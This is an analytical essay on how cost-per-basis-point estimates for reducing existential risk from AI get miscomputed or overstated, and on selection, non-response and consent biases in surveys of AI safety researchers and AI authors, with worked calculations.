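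SoGive's post is a good example of the confusion. SoGive calculated that a basis point was worth at least £4 billion, at £5,000 per life. Most people in the thread had given much lower figures, and SoGive concluded that they had probably discounted for uncertainty. Some may have, but several were estimating what a basis point would cost, which can be far less than a buyer would be willing to pay.

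Confusing value with cost can also make a discouraging figure look encouraging. "$1 billion per basis point" makes existential risk work sound important if it is the value of the result, but expensive if it is the cost. It is also a permissive funding threshold, because a movement with $10 billion that paid $1 billion for each basis point would spend everything to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Sempere instead based his threshold on what the money had to achieve. He asked what price would let the available money, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, remove all of the risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. That gave him an average of $5.4 million per basis point, though his figures are guesses too.

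### A conversion that does not add up

Sempere's review also contains an apparent slip that would make a project look far cheaper than it is. He reports that the default settings of the Rethink Priorities model have a large AI project reducing existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points:

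$8 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $133 million

$20 billion ÷ 60 ≈ $333 million

These are 83 times his figures. His would be right only if the project removed 50 percentage points of risk. The gap is wider if the 0.6% is a share of the existing risk. With a baseline risk of 10%, the project would then remove six basis points, at a cost of $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each.

The 0.6% was itself second-hand. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' announcement of the model, someone derived it from a 3% chance of success and several other factors. Another reader objected that 3% was roughly the chance of any effect, good or bad, and that the calculation left out the chance of making things worse. Both corrections would raise the cost further. Rethink Priorities' written introduction to the model does not list the defaults for this project, and its staff expected to update some of the example projects.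 The inputs Sempere mentioned can't produce his result, so he may have taken his dollar figures from another version of the model or used an input he didn't mention.

The difference is enough to reverse a funding decision. At $1.6 million to $4 million, the project would beat Sempere's most demanding threshold of $5.4 million, at which he advises funders to give enthusiastically. At $133 million to $333 million, it would do worse than ordinary safety research at $27 million.

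Rethink Priorities had never recommended relying on these default settings. It first intended them to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but its team could not agree on the values. One of its staff then told readers to put "very little trust" in the project defaults. A user replied that the organisation was underestimating how often people would keep the defaults, particularly the people it most wanted to influence, and Rethink Priorities accepted the criticism. Most users of a complicated model change a few inputs at most, so the results based on its placeholder values can become the best known.

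### Jones's paper and the thousandfold shortfall

A more formal estimate can lose its caveats in the same way. Jones writes in the abstract that annual spending of 5% of GDP on reducing AI risk "could be justified, depending on the effectiveness of such investment". In October 2025 a forum user summarised the paper in a post with a more definite title, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the title means that funding should be more than a thousand times higher.

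Jones's assumptions about effectiveness are easier to judge in basis points. In his formula, spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

risk = part that cannot be removed + removable part × e^(−effectiveness × spending)

Jones assumed a baseline risk of 1%, half of it removable, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. That is 25 basis points for about $29 trillion, or $1.2 trillion per basis point. Even the first dollars would reduce risk at a cost of over $800 billion per basis point, hundreds of times the highest price Zhang was considering. Jones therefore assumed that money is much less effective than people on the forum believed, and he still recommended spending a great deal of it.

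That combination is suspicious, and it can be checked by hand. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk by 25 basis points is worth $25,000 to each American, but the spending would cost each of them about $85,000. The first dollars spent return slightly more, but still only about 40 cents each. Yet Jones's baseline recommendation is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which comes to more than one and a half years' GDP, even though he values removing all of the removable risk at only 60% of one year's GDP.

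The January and March 2025 drafts appear to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of the cost would reduce optimal spending at the baseline to zero. The simulation results come from the same formula, so they are weaker evidence for large spending than they seem. The general argument still holds for people who think the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, about the median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollars would return roughly twice their cost, even if future generations are given no weight.

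Impatient_Longtermist did not make that mistake, but the summary leaves out everything Jones wrote about effectiveness, including the condition in the abstract and the simulations in which optimal spending was zero. It gives Jones's conclusion as a range of 1% to 8% of GDP, which he did not propose. Spending of at least 1% was optimal in 65% of the simulations, and 8% was the average across the simulations. The summary also changes "could be justified" to "should be spending".

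Jones's wording had meanwhile become more cautious. In January he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", and in March that it "could be optimal". He also added a sentence to the March draft's introduction explaining that willingness to pay must be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

One of the forum post's errors makes its spending range too low. It converts 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, but 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The post then divides its dollar range by global AI safety spending of just over $100 million, and claims that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. It doesn't explain whether the $100 million includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which could change the multiple considerably. Its author linked to the paper and disclosed that AI had helped to write the post.

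A commenter soon noticed that Jones values a life at $10 million, when charities can save one for about $5,000. This is Sempere's distinction between worth and cost. The post's author agreed, and replied that Jones was probably trying to persuade policymakers, who use the higher value in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't support the post's title, because a government can value a life at $10 million and still have no effective way to spend another $290 billion on AI safety.

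The Indian newspaper DT Next kept more of the reasoning, including that Jones had considered how effective the spending would be. But it described his result as holding in "almost every scenario", where the abstract has "most". The stronger wording fits the handful of cases in which Jones changed one input at a time, since the recommended spending was above 5% of GDP in all of them, but it doesn't fit the simulations.

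### Whether favourable figures travel further

Favourable figures probably spread more, because people who want more money for AI safety have a motive to repeat them. A claim that the field is underfunded by a thousandfold also makes a better title than a statement that the answer depends on an input nobody has measured. When people summarise an estimate, they usually cut the caveats first to save space.

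Only some of the cases here made risk reduction look cheaper or the estimates more certain. Sempere's conversion made a project look 83 times cheaper, and the retelling of Jones removed the main reason for doubt. But SoGive's median was ten times Zhang's lowest price, and Grilo used his own median to argue against two popular claims, one about climate change and one about extinction risk. The most favourable figure in the discussion of SoGive's post came from a reader who thought that work on slowing down AI could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point, but Sempere's later list of thresholds doesn't include it.

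Nobody appears to have measured whether favourable estimates of AI risk reduction are repeated more often than unfavourable ones. These few cases can't answer this question, since they are known because people repeated the figures. Zhang's figure may have spread simply because it was early, easy to quote and in a convenient unit, when there was little else to cite.

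## Who ends up in surveys of AI safety researchers

SoGive built its threshold from a few forum answers and recommended a proper survey as a replacement. Surveys of people who work on AI risk exist, and donors can use them to get a baseline risk and opinions about which work would lower it. But the published results include only the opinions of people who entered the field, received an invitation, responded, reached the question and, in some surveys, agreed to publication.

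In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. They published the answers of the 59 who consented. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

The survey also covered resources. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to go into AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned takeover, in which AI systems themselves take control (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). They could name up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked highest, while technical AI safety research came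 tenth of 14, with only 15% naming it.

A donor could act on any of these results. Replacing the 5% median from the large survey of AI researchers with 25% makes a project that removes a given share of the risk look five times cheaper per basis point of risk removed. The answers on sub-fields might persuade a funder to move money from laboratories to lobbying. The survey is good evidence of what its 59 respondents believed, but whether it shows what experts in general believe depends on why the other experts are missing.

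### Choosing the field

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe seldom choose a career in preventing one. Suppose 1,000 machine-learning graduates consider working on AI safety, of whom 700 put the risk at 2%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If 7 of the people at 2%, 10 of those at 10% and 30 of those at 40% join the field, the median estimate in the field is 40%, compared with 2% among all the graduates. A survey answered by all 47 would accurately report the field's median as 40%.

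The 40% figure could still be right, since the worried graduates may have thought harder about the question, and people learn things after they join. But knowledge and prior belief both lead people into the field, and we can't separate their effects by surveying its members.

titotal, who ran the simulation of overestimated threats, made this point about the Summit survey and extended it to timelines. Someone who expects advanced AI to be a long way off has less reason to work on AI safety now. Researchers who worry mainly about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would turn up at a summit on existential security.

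Interest in the subject can lead people to give high estimates even without professional experience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among the audience at a Harvard event was in the 40–60% range before the event. The survey adapted its question from one that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023, with a median of 5%. The wording was slightly different, the Harvard audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal in between. Still, people who had only chosen to attend a public event gave a median twice that of the Summit's professionals.

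The lowest answer in the Summit survey was also 5%, so no published answer was below the AI researchers' median. The gap is slightly less striking because the Summit question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war. AI researchers are also a selected group, since someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it.

### Getting onto the list

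A survey's sampling frame is the list of people who could have been invited to take it. For the Summit survey, it was the event's guest list. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) describes how the list for the first such event was compiled. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. The organisers expected about 160 attendees. They said they wanted a mix of people that would make useful connections, and were not trying to gather those doing the highest-value work.

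That is an odd sampling frame for a survey of "leaders and key thinkers", though it is a sensible way to plan a conference. The organisers of the 2026 event used that phrase to describe their respondents, but their list may have been compiled differently.

One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a cluster of views associated with effective altruism and a few research hubs close to it. The critic roughly guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also recommended a reading list, which included several widely read memos by prominent people arguing for giving more priority to AI-enabled human takeover. In the critic's account, the organisers gave guests who mostly agreed memos by central figures in the group, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's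 leaders.

An organiser replied that the first part of the criticism was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start, but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its operators want, did well in the voting, while some of the highlighted ones did not. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before the event, and many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser did not have complete data on this.

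The voting suggests that the organisers did not impose the emphasis on human takeover, but it can't show that the guest list was balanced, since the voters were the guests. Submission times would help in assessing the concern about the reading list, because people who answered early could not have been influenced by memos they had not yet seen. Without them, the organiser's account is plausible, and the critic's worry about the memos is probably less important than the makeup of the guest list.

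Another commenter named five groups that care about existential risk but don't fit the cluster: people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for very high risk estimates; campaigners for a pause in AI development; academic machine-learning researchers; people who study social and multi-agent risks; and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. More people from MIRI would raise the median, while more academics would probably lower it.

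The same commenter also complained that an event of this size includes too many people who aren't leaders. A single guest list could not easily be both small enough to satisfy this commenter and broad enough to satisfy the first critic.

Other surveys have built their lists differently. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives of five other organisations to pass the survey on. The total is approximate because, at OpenAI, a colleague posted the survey in a channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many of them did fit it.

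For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues wanted to rank 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They mainly invited first authors of papers they had cited as examples of each area, so researchers who had already published in one of the areas were the most likely to be invited. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) approached 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society.

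*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had the broadest recruitment. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see what the others said, and can then revise their ratings. Participants came from the team's own database of experts, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. They needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. This kept out people who were only curious, but qualified people could still volunteer because they were worried.

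An informal survey on AI grantmaking, which asked respondents how they valued different goods, had the loosest sampling frame. It sought responses from readers of a blog who had experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, and nobody knows how many readers qualified.

### Answering

Unit non-response means that an invited person does not take the survey at all. Where the number of invitations is known, most people usually didn't answer:

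| Survey | Invited | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | about 117 | 44 (38%) |
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety* | 92 | 51 (55%) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 (10%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, database and nominations | 826 | 163 (20%) |
| Saeri and colleagues, networks and self-nomination | unknown | 109 |
| Grantmaking survey | unknown | 61, of whom 50 counted |
| Summit survey, 2026 | not published | 59 consented; total not published |

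The Delphi study's 20% response rate covers only 163 of its 272 experts. No response rate can be calculated for the other 109, because there is no count of the people who saw the form or the message and ignored it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteered may be more concerned about AI than experts generally.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which asked AI safety and ethics researchers about research on human participants, warns that those who volunteered for interviews probably already favoured such research.

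Busy people may also be less likely to respond. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports on a survey that took about 15 minutes and earned each respondent a $40 donation to an organisation. One respondent expected the sample to lean heavily towards people who were less involved in the field and valued their time less. AE Studio replied that the donation was equivalent to $160 an hour, or about $330,000 a year, and that the organisations represented and the number of funded researchers were better evidence than one respondent's expectation. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the respondents were amateurs, but it is weaker evidence that their opinions were typical, since well-funded researchers with many complaints may be more willing to respond.

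For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, looking for a range of opinions but also for people who were easy to track down. He approached some members of MIRI's team, whose likely views are known, but none was available. Many of the 17 criticised MIRI, and he had little chance to include its side. He had chosen people who took existential risk seriously, but they were still far from unanimous, and he found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected.

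Bensinger checked his own survey for this kind of imbalance, since his colleagues at MIRI might have been more willing to reply. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and only slightly more, 19%, of the respondents who gave an affiliation. But 17 of the 44 respondents gave no affiliation, and nobody named DeepMind, one of the organisations he had tried to reach. He also warned that respondents might have known his views and answered accordingly. Even if they did, the results fell short of his prediction. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations to give more than a 10% chance that humanity would lose most of its future because of too little technical research, and 11 of 19 (58%) did.

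### Reaching the question

People who take a survey can also skip a question or stop before reaching it. This is called item non-response, and it can mean that very few people answered a particular question even when the survey had a reasonable number of respondents overall.

The ranking by O'Brien and colleagues is an extreme case, largely by design. They told respondents to rate only what they knew, and the average respondent rated about five of the 105 areas. The top area, forecasting how new abilities emerge as AI models grow, received a perfect score for importance, but only three people rated it. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional.

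They also left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on importance or on tractability (how much progress money could buy). This was statistically sound, but it means that an area with only two active researchers can't appear, however promising they think it is. Donors often look for such neglected areas, and a reader of the ranking might mistake an area's absence for a low score.

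In the Delphi study, experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. In the Summit survey, all 59 respondents gave a date by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that can automate most jobs, but only 48 answered an optional question about a 25% chance. In the grantmaking survey, a reader noticed that two questions had many missing answers, all from the earliest respondents, apparently because the author added those questions after the survey opened. If so, the gaps reflect when people answered rather than what they thought, and are harmless unless keen readers answered first.

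Free-text comments can also be unrepresentative. Bensinger found that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave a substantial comment, so reading only the comments would make his respondents seem more pessimistic than they were.

### Agreeing to publication

The last filter is consent to publication. The Summit's organisers published only the answers of people who consented, and acknowledged that this added to the bias from the choice of attendees. They did not publish the number who attended, but if the 2026 event was as large as the one planned in 2023, the 59 people whose answers were published would be 37% of attendees. They also did not publish how many people answered but withheld consent, so readers can't tell how many of the other attendees declined to answer at all.

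The number matters because some of the results are close. The lean against more work on misaligned takeover adds up to only eight points across 59 people, so nine more respondents who each wanted more work would have reversed it. The preference for more work on human takeover is much stronger and would hold even if a good many of the missing answers went against it.

It is hard to tell whether this filter raises or lowers the risk estimates. The best clue comes from the discussion of Bensinger's survey, which had no such filter because he published everyone's answers with the names removed. Someone who kept a database of published estimates noticed that the survey's averages would rank about fourth highest among roughly 15, even though many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. One suggested explanation was that people avoid stating alarming numbers in public.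 Another commenter had given uncharacteristically low numbers in conversation, and had felt uneasy about giving honest ones in a 2020 survey, for fear of making the community look weird.

If Summit attendees felt the same way, those with the highest estimates would have been the most likely to withhold consent, and the published median would be too low. But the comparison is weak evidence, because many of the earlier estimates covered a shorter period or a narrower kind of catastrophe, which would also make them lower. At an event devoted to existential risk, an attendee might be just as embarrassed by an estimate of 1%. Employees of AI companies might withhold consent whatever their estimate, to avoid trouble at work.

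Saeri and colleagues avoided the problem by letting experts choose to become co-authors, be named in the acknowledgements or remain anonymous, and by counting their ratings in every case.

### Respondents who rate their own work

Questions about interventions have all of these problems. The people who know most about a line of research also usually have a stake in the answer, because they work on it and often depend on grants for it.

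Researchers are likely to rate their own area highly even without a financial incentive, because people tend to choose areas that look promising to them. Marks's result about options that pass a threshold applies to careers too, so on average the people who chose an area will have overestimated it, even if they are honest. Those who lose faith in it tend to leave, and then no longer count as its experts. But specialists also know things that outsiders don't, so an outsider's low rating may come from ignorance.

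O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone to rate areas within their expertise partly to make any favouritism more uniform. This works if specialists in every area exaggerate equally. Suppose well-informed outsiders would give two areas 3.5 out of 5 each. If specialists in the first add 0.3 and specialists in the second add 1, the second will rank clearly higher even though outsiders would rate them the same. Researchers in an area that depends on winning new grants might well exaggerate more than researchers in an area with permanent posts. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own areas.

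They also report that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, and call this a strong signal for funders. The signal is fairly weak, because respondents had picked the categories they knew and each needed to find only one area that met both criteria. To judge tractability, respondents had to say whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, and some could reasonably hope to receive part of such a sum.

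Still, the respondents gave some areas low scores. They gave access control for AI models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and put much of the theory of machine learning near the bottom, even though at least some of the people who rated it presumably work on it. If favouritism had dominated the survey, the scores would have been bunched near the top.

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, respondents agreed on average with each of the 50 statements about what AI companies should do, but they didn't have to choose between measures. O'Brien and colleagues cite this survey to support their finding that tests for dangerous capabilities are among the most promising work. It offers limited support because both surveys drew respondents from companies, universities and nonprofits where people work on AI safety, and some of the same people may have answered both.

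The Delphi study allows a rough check on whether specialists favour the risks they work on. Specialists rated the severity of each risk in their own areas, while all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked high on both measures. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among everyone's concerns but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings, the opposite of what such favouritism would produce. But because the two questions differ, the gap may only mean that people worry about overreliance without thinking it likely to cause deaths.

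Among Bensinger's respondents at the five organisations, 10 of the 15 technical researchers put the chance of humanity losing most of its future through too little technical research above 10%, while only one of the four who did strategy alone did so. This difference is consistent with people favouring their own kind of work, but with only four strategy researchers it could easily be due to chance.

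The grantmaking survey used one extra graduate from a programme like MATS as its unit of value, and the median respondent valued a graduate as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. A critic who admitted to being biased complained that respondents had valued a five-point improvement in United States AI policy about the same as 13 technical academics, and so had greatly overrated the alignment community relative to the government. Another reader replied that a five-point improvement was too vaguely defined to make the comparison very meaningful. The survey's author had split the responses by technical and policy experience and found no interesting difference. This is evidence against respondents simply favouring their own speciality, although 50 people recruited from one blog may share a view of the government whatever their job.

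The Summit result on technical research is hard to interpret for a related reason. A low vote would be surprising from technical researchers but not from policy staff. Respondents were also choosing where to put *more* resources, so an attendee could think technical research the most valuable work and still leave it out because they thought it already had enough money. The question about misaligned takeover is similarly ambiguous. The critic of the reading list pointed out that some people would have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another, while others would have felt free to ask for more of everything.

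People can benefit from criticizing their own field. AE Studio found that alignment researchers did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. That finding is a good argument for more funding, and AE Studio took it as support for neglected approaches to alignment, which are the kind it pursues.

### Asking experts for a risk reduction

Two of these surveys come close to asking how much risk some work would remove. In one, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the expected future with a world that makes a huge effort on technical research, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrives. The median answer was 20%. That is roughly the most that respondents thought technical research could achieve, and it doesn't show what the next $10 million would do. Even this maximum depended on the details of the scenario, since one respondent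 would have given a higher number if the researchers were to build the AI themselves instead of leaving instructions for someone else.

The Delphi study goes further. Experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each risk by 2030 in a business-as-usual scenario and again in one where companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The difference is a risk reduction elicited from experts:

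| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to release AI) | 16.6% | 7% |

Severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work. They also worded the scenario on the assumption that the efforts are cost-effective, so the answers can't be evidence for that.

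The size of the reductions may be weak evidence about particular measures. The chance of catastrophe fell by between 40% and 60% for each of the four risks in the table, as one might expect if many experts took "mitigation" to mean cutting the risk roughly in half. Saeri and colleagues also warn that larger risks have more room to fall, and that their design can't distinguish this from experts believing those risks are easier to reduce.

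The scenario has no budget, so these answers don't give a cost per basis point of risk reduction. A fundraiser could still get an impressive figure by making up a budget. If the mitigations cost $10 billion, a fall of about ten percentage points, or 1,000 basis points, would cost $10 million per basis point, less than half Sempere's median for AI safety research. But "catastrophe" in the Delphi study includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, a far lower bar than the existential catastrophe in Sempere's estimate.

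## How far non-response could change a survey's result

Most people invited to these surveys did not answer, and nobody knows what they would have said. But a reader who knows the response rate can calculate how much the missing answers could have changed the result.

### The worst case

The most cautious calculation assumes nothing about the people who didn't answer. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's 2021 survey, 44 of the about 117 people invited answered (38%). If their mean answer to a question about probability was m, the mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.38m, if the other 73 would all have said 0%, to 0.38m + 0.62, if they would all have said 100%. For example, a respondent mean of 30% gives a range of 11% to 74%.

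The median could be anything from 0% to 100%, because more than half the answers are missing and could all be at either extreme. When more than half of the people answer, their answers limit what the median can be. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* received answers from 51 of 92 people, so the median of all 92 must lie roughly between the fifth lowest and the fifth highest of those 51 answers.

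The same method works for shares. At the 2026 Summit, 43 of the 59 people whose answers appeared (73%) wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover. If 160 people attended, the share among all of them is between 27% (if none of the others agreed) and 90% (if all of them did). The published answers alone therefore don't establish that most attendees held this view. But it is implausible that all the missing people disagreed, so a more useful calculation needs some assumption about them.

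### Who is more willing to answer

One such assumption is how much more willing the supporters of a view are to take part than its opponents. The odds of a view are the number of people who hold it for each person who doesn't, and

observed odds = true odds × (supporters' participation rate ÷ opponents' participation rate)

The Summit's 43 to 16 result is a 73% majority, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If supporters were twice as likely as non-supporters to take part, the true odds would be 1.34 to 1, and support would be 57%. If they were three times as likely, support would be 47%.

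Non-response can more easily erase a smaller majority. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If "more than half" meant 55%, the majority would disappear if supporters were only 1.22 times as likely to answer as other researchers.

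The response rate isn't in this formula. Surveys with 10% and 40% response rates are equally distorted if supporters are twice as likely as opponents to answer in both. A very high response rate still helps, because it limits how large this difference can be. If opinion is evenly divided and 90% of people answer, supporters can be at most 1.25 times as likely to answer as opponents.

### How weak a correlation is enough

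Meng's identity, which Chooi applied to election polls, gives a survey's error as the correlation between answering and opinion, times √((1 − f) ÷ f), times the standard deviation of opinion, where f is the response rate. When people are evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The table uses that value to calculate the error and shows the worst-case range for comparison.

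| Response rate | Worst-case range if 60% of respondents agree | Error from a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 33% to 78% | 2.3 points |
| 38% | 23% to 85% | 3.2 points |
| 15% | 9% to 94% | 6.0 points |
| 10% | 6% to 96% | 7.5 points |
| 4% | 2% to 98% | 12.2 points |

A correlation of 0.05 is very weak. At a 15% response rate, it means about 17% of supporters and 13% of opponents answer.

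This is consistent with the odds calculation. If supporters are twice as likely to answer whatever the response rate, the correlation shrinks as that rate falls, by just enough to keep the error the same.

### Going back to people who had not answered

All three calculations need information about non-respondents to give a precise answer, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, did so after a survey about when machines would be able to do most human jobs and how that would turn out. Of the 549 people they had invited, 170 answered. They worried that people who thought the idea confused would stay away. At least one such person, the philosopher and well-known AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, did, replying that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

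Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, explaining that their answers would help to measure bias. Three did. Two were from a list of highly cited AI authors, and they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's mean and median. The third, from a conference on the philosophy of AI, expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected a later date, but acknowledged that three answers were too few to be confident. People who answer when pressed may also differ from the 25 who still didn't.

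The response rates of the four groups in the survey are more informative:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Highly cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The probabilities assume that someone eventually builds such machines. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so those people knew who was asking. These groups were more worried and answered much more often. The published mean for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to 12%, so about a third of the published figure came from the difference in response rates between groups. Reweighting can't correct for differences within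 a group between people who answered and people who didn't.

### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-documented attempt to limit non-response, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. People often use its 5% median as a baseline risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 15% answered.

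Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they responded. The invitation was not completely neutral, because it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues also tested payment by offering $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the offer was then extended to everyone. Payment should reduce non-response bias, since it attracts people with no particular interest in the subject.

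Item non-response was small. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Many questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers, but only because each went to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. The version of the extinction question that the Harvard event later adapted got 1,321 answers, and most of the other respondents answered one of two similar versions. The medians for the three versions were 5% or 10%. Everyone also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, and the median was 5%.

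To examine unit non-response, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 randomly chosen non-respondents. The share working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Such gaps need not change the results much. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers, so even if the share of women giving a particular answer differed from the share of men by 20 percentage points, women's under-representation would shift the overall share by less than one point. Some of the bias may have lowered the risk estimates. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a median extinction risk of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

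These checks can compare respondents and non-respondents on traits such as job, sex and country, but not on their opinions about AI. Two people who share those traits may disagree completely about AI, and only one may be willing to answer a survey about it.

### How secure the 5% is

When the results of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, came out in January 2024, a critic and the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments about non-response. The critic thought that a 15% response rate made the survey weak evidence about AI researchers in general, and noted that some leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. Christiano asked for an estimate of how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If researchers with that level of worry were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would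 be about 20%. Christiano thought even a factor of two would be surprising, because the invitation was vague. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were around a factor of 1.5. A difference of that size would make the true share about 30% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, or about 50% if they were less likely.

Christiano's reasoning is sensible and supports the claim that a large minority of AI researchers see a serious risk. The claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more is less secure. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, which is 1.37 times as many as gave a lower figure. If researchers in the first group were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest, the true median would be below 5%. Response rates of just over 17% in the first group and just under 13% in the second would be enough. With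 Christiano's factor of 1.5, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 48%.

But the practical effect would be small. The mean answer was 9%. If the people below 5% averaged 1%, a factor of 1.5 would lower the mean to about 7.6%. For a donor who uses the mean as the baseline risk, the cost per basis point would rise by less than a fifth. That hardly matters when a guess about effectiveness could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

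The critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and paying them $100 each. By Meng's identity, this would improve the survey if it raised the response rate, even with fewer respondents in total. At a 30% response rate, the same correlation would cause about a third less error than at 15%. But Grace replied that $100 payments had been tried the year before and, if anything, had lowered the response rate.

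### What the critics and the organisers each got right

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, said she ignored the survey invitation because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as people in general, but 59% of those who did respond gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about the same as everyone else. The share was lower, at 48%, among researchers with 20 years or more in their field.

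Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey lost respondents who would have lowered its estimates. But the sample included at least one critic. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who considered the extinction questions baseless speculation, took part and regretted it afterwards.

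Katja Grace, who leads the survey and runs the research project AI Impacts, answered such doubts in the project's *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She argued that if the questions put sceptics off, many people would have stopped on reaching them, but hardly anyone did. She added that even if the people who dropped out or skipped questions were always the least concerned, the medians would still be 5%.

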